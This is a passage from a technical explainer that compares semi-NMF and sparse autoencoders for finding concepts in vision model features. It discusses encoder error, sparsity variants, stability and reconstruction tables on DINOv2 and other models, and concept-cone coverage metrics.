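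Adding the detector to an image's features would therefore lower the second feature, which the concept never does, and any change in the output could come from that side effect. Steering and deletion tests should use the writing direction instead. Even a perfect detector shows only that the information is present in the features. If a class score is the dot product of the features with a weight vector v, one more unit of concept j, whose writing direction is wⱼ, changes that score by v·wⱼ, which can be zero even if the concept is easy to detect.

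## How does it differ from a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns two vectors for each concept, one that detects it and one that writes it. For an image with features a, it computes

u = ReLU(Ea + b) and â = Wu + c.

The rows of E are the detectors, and b sets how large a detector's dot product must be before its concept switches on. The columns of W are the concept directions, c is a fixed offset and â is the reconstruction. SAE papers usually call the entries of u codes, but they do the same job as a row of U, so "activations" fits both. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training adjusts E, b, W and c together to minimise the average over all images of

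‖a − Wu − c‖² + λ‖u‖₁,

with every direction held at length 1.

ReLU makes the activations non-negative and nothing restricts the signs in W, so an SAE has the same sign constraints as semi-NMF. If the two methods find different concepts in the same features, these constraints cannot be the reason. Apart from the offset, the SAE's objective is also the one Parekh and colleagues use for semi-NMF with a sparsity penalty.

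### One pass instead of one optimisation per image

Semi-NMF finds an image's activations by solving a non-negative least-squares problem. An SAE replaces this with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, which is much faster but can give a worse answer.

In the earlier example with directions (1, 0) and (1, 1), an encoder with detectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) and no offsets is exact for every image inside the cone. For the image (1, −1), which lies outside the cone, ReLU sets the negative activation to zero without adjusting the other, so the squared error is twice that of non-negative least squares.

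Different detectors would not solve this. The correct activation for the first concept is the first feature minus the second when both concepts are present, but the first feature alone when the second feature is negative. A single detector followed by a ReLU computes only one linear formula wherever its output is positive, so it cannot give the correct activation in both cases.

The amortisation gap is the extra error from using the encoder instead of the best activations for the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), it is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough. With a small dictionary of linearly independent directions, a ReLU encoder can be exact for every image inside the cone. With more concepts than features, it generally cannot be, and *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse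 Autoencoders* (2024) proves that such an encoder must leave a gap even where an exact sparse method could recover the true activations. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives the intuition that one linear step and a ReLU are too simple to recover many activations from fewer features. The gap can still be small in practice.

The encoder is closely related to the solver it replaces. If c is zero and the activations start at zero, one step of projected gradient descent on the penalised problem, with step size η, gives

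u = max(0, 2ηWᵀa − ηλ).

This is a ReLU encoder with E = 2ηWᵀ and every entry of b equal to −ηλ, so a negative b acts like a sparsity penalty. Later steps would correct for the overlap between directions. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel and colleagues similarly liken semi-NMF's repeated steps to an encoder with several layers.

The encoder also affects the dictionary, because training fits the directions to the activations this encoder can produce. Different directions might work best with exact activations.

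### More concepts than features

Semi-NMF usually has far fewer concepts than features, such as 20 concepts for 4,096 features. SAEs often have more concepts than features because many researchers suspect that models represent more concepts than they have features. A model could fit the extra concepts into the same space if only a few of them occur at once, an idea known as superposition. In most of their experiments, Fel and colleagues use five times as many concepts as features, or 3,840 concepts for DINOv2's 768 features.

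Plain semi-NMF would be useless with more concepts than features. Gillis and Kumar's construction gives 769 directions that can rebuild any collection of 768-dimensional vectors exactly with non-negative activations, whatever the images show. Sparsity is therefore optional in a small semi-NMF but necessary in any method with more concepts than features.

Some SAEs enforce sparsity with an L1 penalty, which also shrinks the activations of concepts that are clearly present. A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations for each image and setting the rest to zero. That number is the same for a plain wall and a crowded street, so Batch TopK instead limits the total number of activations across a batch of images. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each concept.

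### Data, cost, unused concepts and the offset

Parekh and colleagues fitted their "dog" dictionary to 3,693 vectors. Fel and colleagues trained their SAEs on over 250 million vectors and went through them 50 times. These vectors came from about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, each of which DINOv2 divides into 196 patches.

An SAE can handle this much data because its size does not depend on the number of images. With 3,840 concepts and 768 features, E and W together have about 6 million entries, and training needs only one batch of images at a time. Semi-NMF has a separate row of activations for every image or patch, but it can also run in batches, and Fel and colleagues trained theirs by gradient descent on the same scale.

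Some concepts may never become active. In a ReLU SAE, a detector whose result is negative for every image receives no gradient, and neither does its direction, so ordinary training cannot revive it. In semi-NMF, an unused concept leaves an empty column in U. With 20 concepts, an analyst can easily spot the empty column and restart the concept from a badly reconstructed image. However, in one comparison with 2,000 concepts, Fel and colleagues found no unused concepts in three standard SAEs, but 6.4% of the semi-NMF concepts were unused.

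The offset c moves the tip of the cone away from the origin. If all the images share a large component, an SAE can put it in c, while semi-NMF needs at least one direction to represent it. Semi-NMF could imitate the offset with an extra concept whose activation is 1 for every image. An offset near the average image has the same disadvantage as centring the features.

### Reconstruction and stability on DINOv2

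Fel and colleagues compared semi-NMF, Convex-NMF and several SAEs on DINOv2, using 2,000 concepts with about 90% of activations at zero. They measured reconstruction quality with R², which is 0% for predicting the average feature vector every time and 100% for a perfect fit. To measure stability, they ran each method four times with different random seeds, paired directions across runs to maximise their similarity, and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs.

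| Method | R² | Stability | Distance from data | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.451 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.551 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.551 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.430 | 5.4 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.087 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.060 | 5.9 |

The SAEs reconstructed the features much better, but the two NMF variants were much more stable. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off on ConvNeXt, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer.

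The gap of 22 percentage points in reconstruction between semi-NMF and the TopK SAE must come from the training procedure, including the L1 penalty used for semi-NMF, and not from the form of the model. Every SAE solution also satisfies the conditions of semi-NMF, apart from the offset, which matters little here because Fel and colleagues standardised the features first. The best semi-NMF with the same sparsity would therefore reconstruct the features about as well as the best SAE, or better. The gap is still a practical advantage for SAEs at this scale, but it is weak evidence about how a semi-NMF with 20 concepts and a good solver would compare.

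The stability score is an average, so a score near 0.5 has more than one possible explanation. It could mean that about half the concepts stay the same between runs while the others are new, as Fel and colleagues suggest, or that every direction moves by about 60 degrees.

A high stability score can also be misleading if the directions are crowded together, because unrelated directions can then match by chance. In the extreme case, two sets of 2,000 random directions in a plane would match almost perfectly. The directions are more crowded in semi-NMF, where a single axis accounts for 19% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% in the TopK SAE. Comparing each score with the score for unrelated dictionaries of similar spread would show how much of the stability is real.

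The distance column is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between each direction and its closest feature vector in the data. For semi-NMF, this similarity is 0.57, an angle of about 55 degrees. Most semi-NMF directions are therefore far from any real patch, as we would expect if nothing stops the cone from widening.

### Archetypal SAEs

The relaxed archetypal SAE in the last row has a TopK encoder but builds each direction as a weighted average of data points. Using all 250 million patches would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues reduce them to 32,000 K-means centroids. They also add a small correction to each direction, which can move it slightly outside the set of possible averages. This SAE combines the reconstruction quality of a TopK SAE with the stability of semi-NMF.

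Part of this stability may come from the starting point. In Fel and colleagues' code, the dictionary always starts as the first k centroids, so runs that share centroids also share an initial dictionary. A theorem in the paper limits how far two archetypal dictionaries can differ, but the limit stays large even when both come from identical data, so it does not establish how much the starting point matters.

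Another experiment used 12 sets of artificial collages. Each collage showed four objects from a pool of 9 to 20. Fel and colleagues trained each method on 2,000 images per set, with one concept for every object, and measured how accurately the best single concept could detect each object.

| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet-50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 83.0% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
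| Convex-NMF | 76.5% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.3% |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 80.5% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 82.2% |
| TopK SAE | 81.4% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 80.1% | 79.9% | 81.3% | 80.5% |
| Archetypal SAE | 94.8% | 96.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |

Semi-NMF beat all three standard SAEs on every model, but it beat the best of them by only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. This test has few images and few concepts, which suits semi-NMF. Most objects are absent from any one collage, so the scores are less impressive than they look. With 20 objects, always answering "absent" would be 80% accurate.

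The archetypal SAE did far better than every other method. Its restriction to averages cannot be the only reason, since Convex-NMF has the same restriction and came last. The different encoder, the starting centroids or the training procedure must also matter.

### Comparing dictionaries by their cones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) compares SAEs with models that learn concepts from human labels. It defines a dictionary's concept cone as the set of all non-negative combinations of the dictionary's directions. A direction from one dictionary is recoverable from another if it lies in the other's cone. The definition also applies to semi-NMF, though the paper does not test that method. With the same dictionary, semi-NMF would map each image to the nearest point in the cone, while an SAE's encoder may map it to a point farther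 away.

Rocchi and colleagues use a concept bottleneck model as their reference. This is a classifier that first scores human-labelled concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the class from these scores. They treat it as only a partial account of the features, and expect a good SAE to recover each of the model's concepts from a few directions and to contain many other concepts.

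They measure this in several ways:

- **Coverage** is the share of the reference directions' squared length that sparse non-negative combinations of the SAE's directions can rebuild.
- **Alignment** pairs each SAE concept with its most similar reference concept. It averages the correlations between their directions and between their activations.
- **Predictability** is the R² of a linear prediction of the reference concepts' scores from the SAE's activations.

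As a check, they compared trained TopK SAEs with untrained ones that had random weights. These are the ImageNet results.

| Model | Coverage, trained | Coverage, random | Alignment, trained | Alignment, random | R², trained | R², random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.172 | 0.868 | 0.208 | 0.101 | 0.709 | 0.318 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.343 | 0.134 | 0.763 | 0.204 |
| DINOv2 | 0.010 | 0.868 | 0.353 | 0.164 | 0.767 | 0.267 |

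The random dictionaries had far higher coverage but did worse on the other two measures. Random directions point all over the space, so their cone is wide and comes close to almost any direction. The same would apply to semi-NMF, because its cone can widen to include more reference directions without changing the fit. High coverage alone is therefore not evidence that a dictionary contains meaningful concepts.

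Rocchi and colleagues explain the result with a proposition that assumes the random cone contains the trained one. This was only roughly true in their measurements. The random cones covered 51 to 63% of the trained directions, and the trained cones covered 10 to 45% of the random ones.

Sparsity and dictionary size also had large effects. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2 and ImageNet, raising the share of active concepts from 0.12% to 10% increased coverage from 0.008 to 0.923, but reduced the correlation between directions from 0.177 to 0.074. In Rocchi and colleagues' table, all six combinations of model and dataset gained most of their coverage after the number of concepts passed twice the number of features. On DINOv2 and ImageNet, coverage rose from 0.010 with twice as many concepts as features to 0.702 with eight times as many. These results contradict their statement that coverage levels off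 beyond about twice as many, which is the dictionary size they recommend.

On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs had the highest alignment on all three models. On ResNet-50, they scored 0.108 and 0.105, compared with 0.083 for TopK and 0.092 for the archetypal SAE. All of these correlations are low, possibly because the two methods use directions for different purposes. The bottleneck model takes a dot product with a direction to detect a concept, whereas the SAE uses the directions in its dictionary to reconstruct the features. These directions can differ considerably for the same concept.

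### When each method fits

Semi-NMF suits a narrow question about a few thousand images or patches, such as what a classifier distinguishes among photographs of trains. With only a few dozen concepts, an analyst can inspect them all, compute exact activations and repeat the factorisation from many starting points. The collage results support using it at this scale, as does Shafran and colleagues' finding that semi-NMF did better than SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. It is less suitable when the collection is so varied that 20 or 50 directions have to combine unrelated things.

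An SAE is the better choice for surveying a whole layer, especially for finding rare concepts, which have little effect on a small dictionary's squared error. In an archetypal SAE with 16,000 concepts, Fel and colleagues found one that was active on barbers but not their customers, and another for the shadows of dogs. These hand-picked examples show what a large dictionary can contain, but not how clear its typical concept is. Surveying a layer this way requires enough data to train thousands of detectors, and a second training run to check which concepts reappear.

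An analyst can also combine the two methods by training an SAE and keeping only its dictionary. Computing the activations for the images of interest by solving a sparse non-negative least-squares problem then removes the encoder's error. If a concept's activation changes substantially, the original value reflected the encoder's limitations as well as the features. This is computationally practical for a few thousand images, but *From superposition to sparse codes* treats exact methods that scale to tens of millions of concepts as an open problem.
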